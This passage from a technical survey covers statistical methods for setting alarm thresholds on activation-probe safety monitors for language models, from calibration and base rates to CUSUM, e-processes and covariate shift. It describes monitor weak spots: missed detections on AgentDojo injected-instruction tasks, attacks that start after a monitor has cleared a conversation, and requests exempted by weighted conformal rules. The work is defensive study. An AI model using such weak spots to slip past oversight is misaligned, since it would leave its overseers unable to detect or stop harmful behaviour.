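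Mishra and colleagues measured the expected calibration error. They sorted predictions into ten bins and averaged the gap between the mean predicted probability and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions. Over the 16 combinations of model and style, the mean error was 0.341 for raw scores, 0.135 after Platt scaling and 0.234 after isotonic regression. They suspect that isotonic regression overfitted the small calibration set.

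An error of 0.341 is very large. A probe that always gave a probability of 0 or 1 and was right 70% of the time, the average accuracy on textbook prose, would have an error of 0.30. We would expect near-certainty from probes trained on only 800 statements, fewer than the number of coordinates in any of the four models' activations.

After Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations still had errors above 0.05, the conventional limit for good calibration. But the test half of the held-out data contained only about 100 statements. With that few statements spread evenly over ten bins, even perfectly calibrated probabilities would show an error of about 0.10 by chance, so much of the remaining 0.135 may be noise. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for AI agents, reports a drop in calibration error from 0.085 to 0.013 for a risk scorer that does not read activations. The test used only 128 synthetic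 cases, and such a low error on so few cases suggests that most of them were easy.

Writing style also affected the best threshold. For one language model, the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles.

### Overconfident ratios in simulation-based inference

Researchers in simulation-based inference have studied overconfidence in neural ratio estimates more thoroughly, because they can test their estimates against known answers. A simulator produces data x from parameters θ, such as the masses of two colliding black holes, and the aim is to infer θ from x. Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to tell genuine pairs of θ and x from shuffled ones, which gives the ratio p(x|θ)/p(x). Multiplying this ratio by the prior probability of θ gives the posterior probability of θ given x. Since the researchers chose θ for each simulation,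 they can count how often a region that should contain the true value 95% of the time actually does.

In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) ran this test on seven problems, from queues and epidemics to gravitational waves, with 1,024 to 131,072 training simulations. Every method they tried, including neural ratio estimation, was overconfident on at least one problem, meaning that its regions were too small and missed the true value too often. Overconfidence was usually worst with few simulations, but using many did not guarantee avoiding it. Averaging the estimates of five separately trained networks consistently helped, though the average could still be overconfident.

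In reply, Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, proposed a penalty that makes the classifier more cautious. If both classes have equal weight and c(x) is the classifier's output, the true probability satisfies

E_p[c(x)] + E_q[c(x)] = ∫ [p(x) + q(x)] · p(x)/[p(x) + q(x)] dx = 1.

They call a classifier that meets this condition balanced, and add λ times the squared deviation from 1 to the usual loss. The best possible classifier is balanced, so the penalty does not change the optimum. They also prove that for any balanced classifier, the true probability of the target class divided by the estimated one averages at least 1 over target data, and the same holds for the reference class over reference data. On average, then, a balanced classifier tends to underestimate the probability of the class each example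 came from.

With λ = 100, the balanced estimator was conservative on every problem and at every number of simulations tested. Its estimates were less informative than without balancing when simulations were few, but this gap closed as the number grew. In one test with 1,024 simulations, a λ of about 25 was enough to remove the overconfidence. When λ reached about 1,000, the classifier drifted towards outputting 0.5 for every input, which satisfies the balance condition but makes the estimate useless.

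Delaunoy and colleagues note that the method applies to any classifier with two classes, so a developer could add the penalty to a probe. But balance doesn't rule out overconfidence. In the worked example, the probe that triples the log ratio is perfectly balanced because its exaggerations on the two sides of x = 1 cancel. A few harmful cases that it wrongly dismisses are enough to satisfy the theorem, because their true probabilities are many times its estimates. Delaunoy and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold on average, not for single cases.

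*Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) calls balancing a partial remedy and mentions Platt scaling after training as another option. In astronomy, *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026) still treats overconfidence as a general risk and corrects for it after training. It is unknown how much of this applies to activations. Hermans and colleagues studied problems with at most three parameters and expected similar or worse behaviour with more.

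### Why a ratio of 1,000 can mean a 1% chance of harm

A correct ratio still has to be combined with the base rate, the share of cases that are harmful. Suppose that one case in 100,000 is harmful and a monitor correctly estimates a ratio of 1,000. The odds of harm before the alarm are 1 to 99,999. Multiplying them by 1,000 gives odds of about 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1%.

A request would need a ratio of about 100,000 to have a 50% probability of being harmful. In the worked example, only one harmful case in a million reaches that ratio. At the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate, a service with a million requests a day, ten of them harmful, would get about 1,000 false alarms and one or two correct ones a day. Such a monitor could select requests for further review, but if it blocked users automatically, almost every block would be a mistake.

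The ratio itself does not depend on the base rate, so a change in the base rate calls for a new threshold but no retraining. Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, builds on this classical result. The threshold that minimises expected cost is

(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (share of benign cases / share of harmful cases).

If missing a harmful case is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and one case in 100,000 is harmful, the alarm threshold is a ratio of about 100. It is then right to stop a request with a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm, even if that seems odd to the user.

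Nobody knows the base rate of a rare kind of misuse precisely, and a tenfold error in it shifts the threshold tenfold. Alsulaimawi's method estimates the base rate from the cases that the classifier itself labels with confidence. When misuse is this rare, confidently mislabeling even a few of 100,000 benign cases as misuse would make the estimate several times too high.

### How many benign cases a threshold needs

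A developer who wants only a reliable false-positive rate can set the threshold from held-out benign scores, without knowing the ratio's scale or the base rate. The obvious method is to choose the score that 5% of the held-out cases exceed, but this often leaves the true false-positive rate above 5%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) tests the method on the same two distributions as in the worked example, using 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each. The threshold kept the true false-positive rate below 5% in only about half of the datasets, because the sample's 5% point is as likely to fall too low as too high.

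To be confident of staying under the limit, the developer has to set the threshold higher, and the highest held-out score is as high as the sample allows. Let α be the largest acceptable false-positive rate and n the number of independent benign cases. A threshold at the highest of their scores is too low only if all n scores fall below the level that a share α of benign traffic exceeds. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so all of them do with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping this chance of failure at or below δ requires

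n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| Largest acceptable false-positive rate | Benign cases needed, 95% confidence | Benign cases needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The formula applies to any score, including a calibrated ratio, a raw logit or a Mahalanobis distance. The benign cases must be independent of one another and absent from the probe's training data, and future benign traffic must follow the same distribution as these cases. A change in traffic or an update to the model can break the last condition.

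Using the minimum number of benign cases controls the false-positive rate but lowers recall. In the worked example, the highest score among 59 benign cases is typically near x = 2.27. Setting the threshold there gives a recall of about 39%, compared with 64% at the exact 5% threshold. With more cases, the developer can set a lower threshold and keep the same confidence. With 1,000 benign cases, the threshold can be the 39th highest score, which raises recall to about 59%.

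The count also depends on what the service treats as one case. An AI agent may give a monitor many chances to raise an alarm during one harmless task. If each chance has a 5% false-positive rate and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in ten is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

If each check has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm and the checks are independent, a task with twenty checks has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If the checks are dependent, the chance over ten checks can be anywhere from 5%, when the false alarms always coincide, to 50%, when they never do. The false-positive rate per row of a dataset therefore doesn't determine the rate per task. The developer can instead set the threshold using the highest score from each benign task, but then each task counts as only one of the 59 cases needed.

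### An audit of four alarm policies

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applied these rules to activation probes in four settings. The first used the high-stakes messages of McKenzie and colleagues. In the second, before Llama 3.2 3B began to answer a request, a probe predicted whether it would refuse. The third used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a tool returns. A probe on Qwen2.5 7B predicted whether the agent would carry them out. The fourth used ST-WebAgentBench, where a probe on the same model predicted whether a web-browsing agent would fail its task.

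Gao fixed every threshold before the test, using independent benign cases and 95% confidence. The table shows the results for the main activation probe in each setting.

| Setting | Benign cases for the threshold | AUROC | False positives and recall, 5% limit | False positives and recall, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
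| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

In the first two settings, adding activations to a text-only monitor improved recall. At the 5% limit, recall rose by 26 percentage points to 64% for high-stakes messages, and by 11 points to 72% for refusals. The text monitor for high-stakes messages used only word features, so the gain might have been smaller with a stronger one. No monitor in any setting reached Gao's preset target of 80% recall at both limits.

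On AgentDojo, each case consisted of ten attempts by the agent at the same task. A case counted as a false positive if the monitor flagged at least one safe attempt and as a detection if it flagged at least one unsafe attempt, so a case could count as both. A secondary probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts. At the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, and at the 10% threshold it caught four. These results are not quite comparable with the AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks attempts rather than how many cases it catches. The sample is also small. It fell short of the minimum of 40 unsafe cases that Gao had set, and catching none of 38 is compatible with a true recall of up to 9%.

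The 10% thresholds failed in the other direction, flagging too many cases. The main activation probe flagged 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7%), and the text monitor and the combined monitor each flagged 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of the activation probe flagging 14 or more would have been only 0.17%, so the test tasks almost certainly differed from the calibration tasks. Since the text monitor did no better, the problem isn't specific to activations. Rescaling the scores would not have helped, because the threshold would have moved with them.

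The overall rate also hid differences between applications. At the 5% limit, every unsafe case that the main monitors caught, and both of the text monitor's false positives, involved the messaging service Slack. The text monitor's false-positive rate was 14.3% on Slack tasks, compared with 2.7% overall.

In the ST-WebAgentBench test runs, the probe could read the agent's activations at 2,237 moments, but many of these came from variants of the same task. Gao had only 23 independent benign tasks for setting the threshold, fewer than the 29 that a 10% limit requires. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao does not count its false-positive rate of zero as a success.

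In the refusal setting, Gao also trained a probe to maximise performance only at false-positive rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false positives. This analysis was exploratory and used test data that Gao had already examined. A version aimed at the 5% limit reduced recall at that limit from 72% to 57%.

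## Adding up evidence over tokens and steps

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so a monitor running alongside it must either raise an alarm or wait for more evidence after each token. For example, the probe in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) updates its scores for unsafe content and hallucination at every position.

Evidence that is too weak to act on at one token can become decisive over many. Suppose each token's activation is a single number that follows N(0.5,1) in harmful text and N(0,1) in benign text, and that tokens are independent. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall is 3.4% for a test on one token and 99.6% for a test on the summed log ratios of 100 tokens. But a monitor that checks the sum after every token has 100 chances to raise a false alarm.

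Alfano and colleagues call a probe stateless if it scores each token using only the current activation, and stateful if it also uses earlier positions, for instance through smoothing, attention or recurrence. The classical sequential tests are stateful in the simplest way, since they carry a single running total from token to token.

### Wald's sequential test

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, adds up log ratios until the total reaches one of two boundaries. At the upper boundary it raises an alarm, and at the lower one it declares the sequence benign. If α is the acceptable false-positive rate and β the acceptable share of missed harmful sequences, the boundaries are approximately

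log[(1 − β)/α] and log[β/(1 − α)].

With α = 1% and β = 5%, the boundaries are 4.6 and −3.0. In the example above, each token adds 0.125 nats on average in harmful text and subtracts 0.125 in benign text. The test therefore takes about 33 tokens on average to flag harmful text and 23 to clear benign text, ignoring the small amount by which the total overshoots a boundary. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 63 tokens. If observations are independent, no test with the same error rates needs fewer of them on average.

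Wald's test assumes that a single distribution produced the whole sequence, which makes the lower boundary dangerous for a safety monitor. A user could start with ordinary programming questions and turn to an attack an hour later, after the test had cleared the conversation and stopped.

### Page's CUSUM

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, looks for a change at an unknown point in the sequence. It starts at S = 0, updates

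S = max(0, S + log ratio)

after every token, and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. The table applies it to six tokens from the original worked example, where the log ratio is 2x − 2.

| Token | x | Log ratio | Plain sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −3.0 | −4.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.8 | −1.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
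| 6 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 8.2 |

With a threshold of 4.6, CUSUM raises an alarm at the fifth token. It was last zero at the second token, which suggests that the change came after that. The plain sum is still below the threshold after six tokens because it includes the negative log ratios from the benign start. After 1,000 benign tokens, it would be around −2,000, and it would take about 1,000 harmful tokens to bring it back to zero. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to find where a model's reasoning becomes confident, equivalently defines S as the largest sum of log ratios over all possible starting points.

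CUSUM responds mainly to sustained shifts, because benign tokens after an isolated spike pull S back down. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses it for this reason to find adversarial text at the end of prompts, but applies it to the model's uncertainty about each token instead of its activations. Isolated spikes are also a problem for activation probes. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on the highest token score could flag harmless exchanges because of single keywords. Requiring several stretches of text to support the alarm improved recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55% over strong baselines.

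Because CUSUM never clears a sequence, it will eventually raise a false alarm on any benign stream that is long enough. If the ratios are correct, a threshold of h guarantees an average of at least eʰ benign tokens before a false alarm, which is only 100 tokens for a threshold of 4.6. The median session in the data of Alfano and colleagues is 19,000 tokens long. Limiting false alarms to about one in 100 sessions of that length requires an average of about 1.9 million tokens, and so a threshold of 14.5. This higher threshold only about triples the detection delay, which is roughly the threshold divided by the average log ratio of a harmful token. At 0.125 nats per token, the delay rises from 37 tokens to 116.

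### E-processes and Ville's inequality

An e-process lets a monitor check the evidence after every token and still limit the probability that a benign sequence ever raises an alarm. It works like the stake of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the text is not benign. After each token, the stake is multiplied by the density ratio. The ratio averages 1 over benign activations, so the game is fair on benign text, and no rule for when to stop playing can make the average stake exceed 1.

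If the gambler stops as soon as the stake reaches 1/α, and a share s of benign sequences reaches that level, the average stake is at least s/α. The average can't exceed 1, so s can't exceed α. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. With α = 1%, the monitor raises an alarm when the product of the ratios reaches 100, and at most 1% of benign sequences will trigger it, however long they run. Ordinary p-values lose their guarantee when the decision to continue depends on earlier results, as *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains.

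An e-value is any non-negative score that averages at most 1 when the text is benign. The density ratio is the simplest e-value, and of all e-values its logarithm grows fastest on average in harmful text. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) states that e-values can be multiplied when each averages at most 1 given everything that came before it. According to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), the expected time to reach a threshold b is approximately log b divided by the average log ratio per observation, the same relation as for CUSUM's delay.

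A probe's ratio for one token at a time can violate this condition even if it is exactly right for a randomly drawn token. Suppose every token in a conversation repeats the activation of the first. The stake after two tokens is then the square of the ratio, which averages 55 over benign activations in the worked example. After enough repeats, the stake would pass any threshold for all benign sequences with x above 1, which are 16% of them.

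To multiply ratios safely, the monitor needs the ratio for each new activation given all the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues show how to get this conditional ratio from classifiers by estimating the ratio for the sequence up to and including the new token, then dividing by the ratio for the sequence without that token. The product of these conditional ratios is the ratio for the whole sequence so far. A gap in coverage at any token leaves that product without a finite value.

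| Tool | Question | Assumption about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | Did the harmful or the benign distribution produce this whole sequence? | Error limits allow dependent tokens if the ratios are conditional; the proof that it is fastest requires independent ones |
| CUSUM | Has a benign sequence turned harmful? | The limit on false alarms allows dependent tokens if the ratios are conditional; the simple formula for delay assumes independent ones |
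| E-process | Is there enough evidence against "benign" to stop now? | Each factor averages at most 1 on benign text, given all earlier tokens |

### How small errors multiply

All three guarantees assume a correct ratio, and a learned ratio is never exactly correct. Suppose the estimated ratio averages 1.02 on benign tokens instead of 1. That 2% error hardly matters for one token, but after 500 independent tokens the expected product is

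1.02⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 20,000.

Ville's argument then gives no useful limit, because with an average of 20,000, every benign sequence could pass 100. *Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing* (2026) finds the same pattern in a method that approximates ratios by simulation, where errors multiply across steps.

The damage depends on how much evidence each token provides. Suppose the estimated ratio is 2% too high at every activation. If harmful activations are shifted by 0.5, as in the example at the start of this section, the log ratio still falls by 0.105 per benign token on average, and the limit on the false alarm rate at a threshold of 100 rises from 1% to about 2%. If they are shifted by 0.1, a correct log ratio falls by an average of 0.005 per benign token. The error adds 0.020 per token, so the total instead rises by 0.015 per token, and a typical benign sequence raises an alarm after about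 310 tokens. Accumulation is therefore most sensitive to estimation error on long sequences of weak evidence, which is also where it should help most.

Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, tested a monitor of this kind on real token streams, to detect a small reasoning model going wrong on 100 school mathematics problems. Their score a, between 0 and 1, combines jumps in the model's uncertainty with verbatim repetition, and does not use activations. At each token, the monitor multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(a − μ₀), where λ sets the size of the bet and μ₀ is supposed to be an upper limit on the average score of healthy text. They then add CUSUM's reset at zero.

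The first run used a μ₀ of 0.15, although healthy text averaged 0.23. Each factor therefore averaged more than 1 on healthy text, and the monitor raised an alarm on 93–95% of all answers. Raising μ₀ to 0.41, the 90th percentile of healthy scores, reduced the false-alarm rate to about 20%, still four times the nominal 5%. Recall was then 46% for the compressed version of the model and 56% for the full-precision version.

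Ettifouri and colleagues give two reasons for the remaining excess. High scores come in runs, so the average score can exceed 0.41 after certain histories, even though the overall average is much lower. CUSUM's reset also erases the gambler's losses, so the game is no longer fair.

They also show that a valid test can be useless. An earlier monitor added the log probability of each chosen token to the model's entropy, which is its average uncertainty about that token. This sum averages exactly zero whenever the model samples from its own distribution, whether or not the text makes sense. When the model confidently repeats itself in a loop, both terms are close to zero, so the sum provides almost no signal.

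### Setting the threshold on whole runs

*E-valuator* (December 2025, revised May 2026) keeps the density ratio but replaces the threshold of 1/α with one learned from data. Its aim is to stop an AI agent's run early if the run will end in a wrong answer. After each step a verifier, which is a second model, scores the run so far. The method then has three parts:

1. On half of the calibration runs, fit the logistic regression for each step, which estimates the ratio of failing to successful runs from all the scores so far.
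2. On the successful runs in the other half, compute the estimated ratio at every step and record the highest value in each run.
3. Set the threshold high enough among these maxima that, with a chosen confidence, no more than a share α of future successful runs will ever exceed it.

A threshold learned from the maxima of held-out successful runs avoids both problems with Ville's threshold. An inflated ratio also raises those maxima, so the threshold rises with it. Steps within a run can be dependent, because each run contributes only one number and only the runs have to be independent. The method needs at least 116 held-out successful runs for an overall limit of 5% with the settings in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026). The paper notes that the guarantee is weaker than Ville's, since an unlucky calibration sample can break it, but that the learned threshold can be much less conservative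 and so catch more failures.

The tests covered three mathematics datasets (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three other question sets (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro), with two agents that use tools and one reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4. The verifiers were weak, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.70. The false-alarm rate, averaged over 50 random splits of each dataset, stayed within the chosen limit on all six. The table shows results for HotpotQA at a limit of 40%. Power is the share of failing runs that the monitor stops.

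| Rule | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Raw verifier score, threshold from held-out runs | 12% | 36% |
| *E-valuator* | 31% | 78% |

The Ville-based threshold exceeded the limit only slightly here, but it also exceeded it on MATH, MMLU-Pro and AIME. The comparison between the last two rows is less clear than it looks, because *E-valuator* also used more of its false-alarm allowance.

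Stopping failing runs early saves computation. On MATH, *E-valuator* kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy (49% instead of 57%) while using 84% of the tokens. The raw, recalibrated and held-out-threshold versions of the verifier needed more than 98% of the tokens for comparable accuracy. At a limit of 30%, *E-valuator* stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other rules.

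These results don't show that the method would work as a tripwire on activations. It uses one verifier score per step, over fairly few steps. Its false-alarm limits of 30% or 40% suit a developer who wants to save tokens but are too high for a service that blocks users. Fitting a separate regression for each of 19,000 tokens would also be impractical.

The proof of the threshold rule allows any running statistic, so a developer could, for example, apply the rule to the highest CUSUM value in each benign conversation. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) calibrates activation probes on the maximum score of each safe response, but its data split leaves only 28 safe responses for calibration, one too few for a 10% limit at 95% confidence. *Learn then Bet* (2026) addresses this shortage by proving error bounds for an agent monitor that uses the same runs for learning and calibration.

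### How late the alarm comes

A monitor may catch harmful text too late. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured the delay in detecting hallucinations, which are passages that a model makes up. The test set contains 2,700 answers from the RAGTruth collection. Human annotators marked the hallucinated passages, and 943 of the answers have at least one. The detectors use 33 features per token, including text statistics, the token's probability, and whether other text supports the claim, but none of the features are activations.

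A theorem by Gary Lorden gives the shortest possible average delay as approximately

log γ / D,

where γ is the average number of clean tokens between false alarms and D is the KL divergence between hallucinated and faithful tokens. Itkin estimated D at 3.5 nats. For a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, γ is 100 and the floor is 4.6/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The table shows how the detectors compared at that rate.

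| Detector | Average delay when it catches an onset, in tokens | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on each token | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees on each token | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The fastest detector also caught the fewest onsets, so part of its speed may come from catching only the easy ones. If every miss counts as a delay until the end of the answer, the average delay is 56–66 tokens. A typical answer has about 120 tokens, so a rate of one false alarm per 100 tokens means more than one per clean answer. Even a delay of 11.5 tokens is too long to stop most hallucinations midway, because the average hallucinated passage is about 11 tokens long.

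Most of the improvement over logistic regression came from a better score for each token. Replacing the linear score with decision trees cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM to the trees cut it by another 4.5. The recurrent network's use of earlier context cut it by a further 1.9 tokens, which is within the noise.

Itkin traces most of the gap between 11.5 tokens and the floor of 1.3 to information lost in the score. The features carry an estimated 3.5 nats per token, but CUSUM can extract only 0.78 from the network's score. Dividing 4.6 by 0.78 gives a delay of 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of about two appears where the formula's assumptions of independent tokens and long sequences fail. Tokens are not independent here, since neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.94.

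Rescaling the score doesn't help. Isotonic regression, which also changes the score's shape, raised the 0.78 nats by only 12%. Much of the 3.5 nats seems to come from differences in how widely the features spread, while the shift in their averages accounts for 0.40 nats. A running total of a roughly linear score mostly reflects the shift in averages. A CUSUM that used the differences in spread caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the decision trees.

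The floor is approximate because Lorden's result is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, and the estimate of D assumes normal, uncorrelated features. A different estimator gave a D of 2.8 nats and a floor of 1.6 tokens. Itkin suggests that activation probes could provide features that better separate the two kinds of token, but does not test any.

### Comparing adjacent windows

CUSUM requires a known distribution after the change. *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* avoids this requirement by comparing the recent past with the period just before it. It joins each run of 10 consecutive observations into one vector to preserve their order, and collects 50 overlapping vectors on each side of a possible change point. RuLSIF then estimates the relative ratio between the two windows, with α = 0.1, and the average of that ratio gives a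 divergence. The score is the sum of the divergences in both directions, because each direction alone can miss a change. In one example, one direction detected a fall in variance and the other detected a rise. Peaks in the score above a threshold count as alarms.

RuLSIF did better than plain uLSIF and KLIEP on four artificial series and two sets of real recordings. When the task was to detect where someone starts and stops talking in noisy speech, the area under the curve averaged 0.940 for RuLSIF, 0.863 for uLSIF and 0.638 for KLIEP. These figures aren't comparable with an ordinary AUROC, because the false-positive rate used to calculate them is the share of alarms that are wrong.

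The method is slow by design because the window after a possible change spans 59 observations, and the monitor must then wait for the score to pass its peak. It was presented as a retrospective method for uses that can tolerate a delay. Together, the two windows span 109 observations, nearly the length of a typical RAGTruth answer.

The high dimension of activations is another obstacle. Ten activations of 4,096 numbers each, joined together, make a vector of 40,960 numbers, and 50 overlapping vectors are far too few to fit a ratio with Gaussian kernels. The original experiments used series with at most ten dimensions, so a developer would have to compress the activations or use probe scores instead. The monitor also has to fit a new ratio at every candidate point. *Deep density ratio estimation for change point detection* (2019), which replaces the kernels with neural networks, describes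 such repeated training as computationally prohibitive.

Adjacent windows are better suited to a service's overall traffic, where each observation is a request and a delay of 59 requests may be negligible. Even there, they can miss a change that is slow enough to look small from one window to the next. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends change detection for deployed language models and notes that the relevant change may be in how each score depends on earlier ones. Once a detector signals such a change, the developer may have to suspend guarantees based on older data and rebuild them.

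## Correcting a monitor when its inputs change

When traffic changes, a developer can sometimes correct a monitor without labelling new data. To do this, the developer weights old examples by the density ratio of new inputs to old ones. This works only if the old data include inputs like the new ones.

If a threshold isn't corrected when inputs change, its false positive rate can be far from the target. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to detect jailbreaks. They set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users, the same thresholds flagged 12% to 20% of benign prompts. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could raise the rate to about 9%, but not to 12%. The probes' benign training examples had included other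 Dolly prompts, so Dolly prompts scored low, which lowered the thresholds.

A shift in inputs can also make alarms rarer. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a probe exceeded its threshold on 10% of text from the Pile, a large training corpus. It did so on 12.7% of chat instructions but 3.8% of answers full of numbers.

The simplest remedy is to reset the threshold using new traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues did this with about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, the false-positive rate fell to between 3% and about 5%. Average recall over 12 jailbreak families also fell, from 77–95% to 40–71%, because the old thresholds had caught many attacks only by flagging too many prompts overall. With the false-positive rate limited to 1%, recall was 19–42%.

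Since nearly all traffic is benign, an unlabelled sample is usually good enough for resetting a threshold. Retraining the probe or measuring its recall on the new traffic requires labels, and weighting the old data can help most with these two tasks.

### Averages over new traffic from old data

Let the target p be the new traffic and the reference q the old, labelled traffic. Suppose that the distribution of inputs has changed but the probability of each label y given an input x has not, a situation known as covariate shift. For any quantity g(x, y), such as a probe's loss on an example,

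E_new[g(x, y)] = ∫ Σ_y g(x, y) P(y|x) p(x) dx = ∫ Σ_y g(x, y) P(y|x) r(x) q(x) dx = E_old[r(x) g(x, y)].

The middle step replaces p(x) with r(x)q(x), which is possible only if q(x) is positive wherever p(x) is. The ratio r(x) is the importance weight of an old example x. A developer can estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which requires no labels. Kernel mean matching would also work, since only the old examples need weights.

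Suppose that benign traffic used to be 90% chat and 10% code, and is now half of each. A chat example gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and a code example a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. If a monitor flags 1% of benign chat and 10% of benign code, its false-positive rate was 1.9% on the old traffic. The weighted average is

0.9 × 0.56 × 1% + 0.1 × 5 × 10% = 5.5%,

which is the rate on the new traffic.

To reset the threshold, the developer adds up the weights of the old benign cases, starting from the highest score, and stops before the sum exceeds 5% of their total weight. The weights can be estimated from all traffic, even though the false-positive rate concerns only benign cases. This works because, under covariate shift, the ratio for benign cases equals the ratio for all traffic times a constant, and dividing by the total weight removes the constant.

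To retrain the probe, the developer multiplies each old example's loss by its weight. Weighting matters mainly when the probe is too simple to fit the relation between input and label everywhere. For instance, a linear probe may be unable to fit both chat and code well, and the weights shift its fit towards code. With enough data, a probe that can represent the true relation learns it with or without weights.

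### When one weight dominates

Weighted examples carry less information than their number suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Equal weights give the actual number of examples. In the chat and code example, 1,000 old cases have an effective sample size of 360. Now suppose that 999 cases have a weight of 1 and the remaining case has a weight of 1,000. The effective sample size is

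1,999² / (999 + 1,000²) ≈ 4.

When one of 1,000 cases holds half of the total weight, a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate can't be below that case's score, whatever the other 999 scores are. If that case scores high, the monitor will catch almost nothing.

Even a moderate shift can greatly reduce the effective sample size. If inputs moved from N(0,1) to N(2,1), as far apart as the two distributions in the worked example, the effective sample size in large samples would be the actual size divided by e⁴ (about 55). Ten thousand old cases would then count as about 180. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, they would usually count as only a few.

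Developers can limit large weights by clipping them at a ceiling or by flattening them (raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1). Relative ratios have a built-in ceiling. All three methods make the estimate more stable but bias it towards the old traffic, as the chat and code example shows.

| Weights for 1,000 old cases | Effective sample size | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
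| None | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| Flattened (square root) | 800 | 3.3% |
| Clipped at 2 | 723 | 3.6% |
| Full | 360 | 5.5% |

Here the bias would lead the developer to set the threshold too low, because the new traffic has more of the cases that cause false alarms. If the new traffic had fewer of these cases than the old, the same bias would lead the developer to set the threshold too high, which would reduce recall.

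### Weighted conformal prediction

An alarm threshold set from a finite sample needs a margin for error. Conformal prediction, which was designed to put intervals around predictions, can provide it. If a new benign case comes from the same distribution as n old ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1, so it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the highest. With 19 old scores, a threshold at the highest of them therefore gives a false-positive rate of at most 5%. This limit holds on average over calibration samples, which is why 19 cases are enough, rather than the 59 that Gao needed for 95% confidence.

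Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the method to weighted data. Old case i receives the share

r(x_i) / [r(x_1) + … + r(x_n) + r(x_new)]

of the total weight. The new case receives the share r(x_new) divided by the same total, and the calculation treats its score as infinite. The threshold is the lowest value with at most a share α of the weight above it. If the ratio is correct up to a constant factor, the chance of flagging a benign new case is at most α.

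Under this rule, a safety monitor can't raise an alarm on a new case whose ratio is too high. Suppose the old cases have a total weight of 1,000 and α is 5%. A new case with a ratio above about 53 then holds more than 5% of the combined weight by itself, so its threshold is infinite. This keeps the false-positive rate within its limit, but it exempts the requests least like the old data. A developer would have to send those requests to a separate review.

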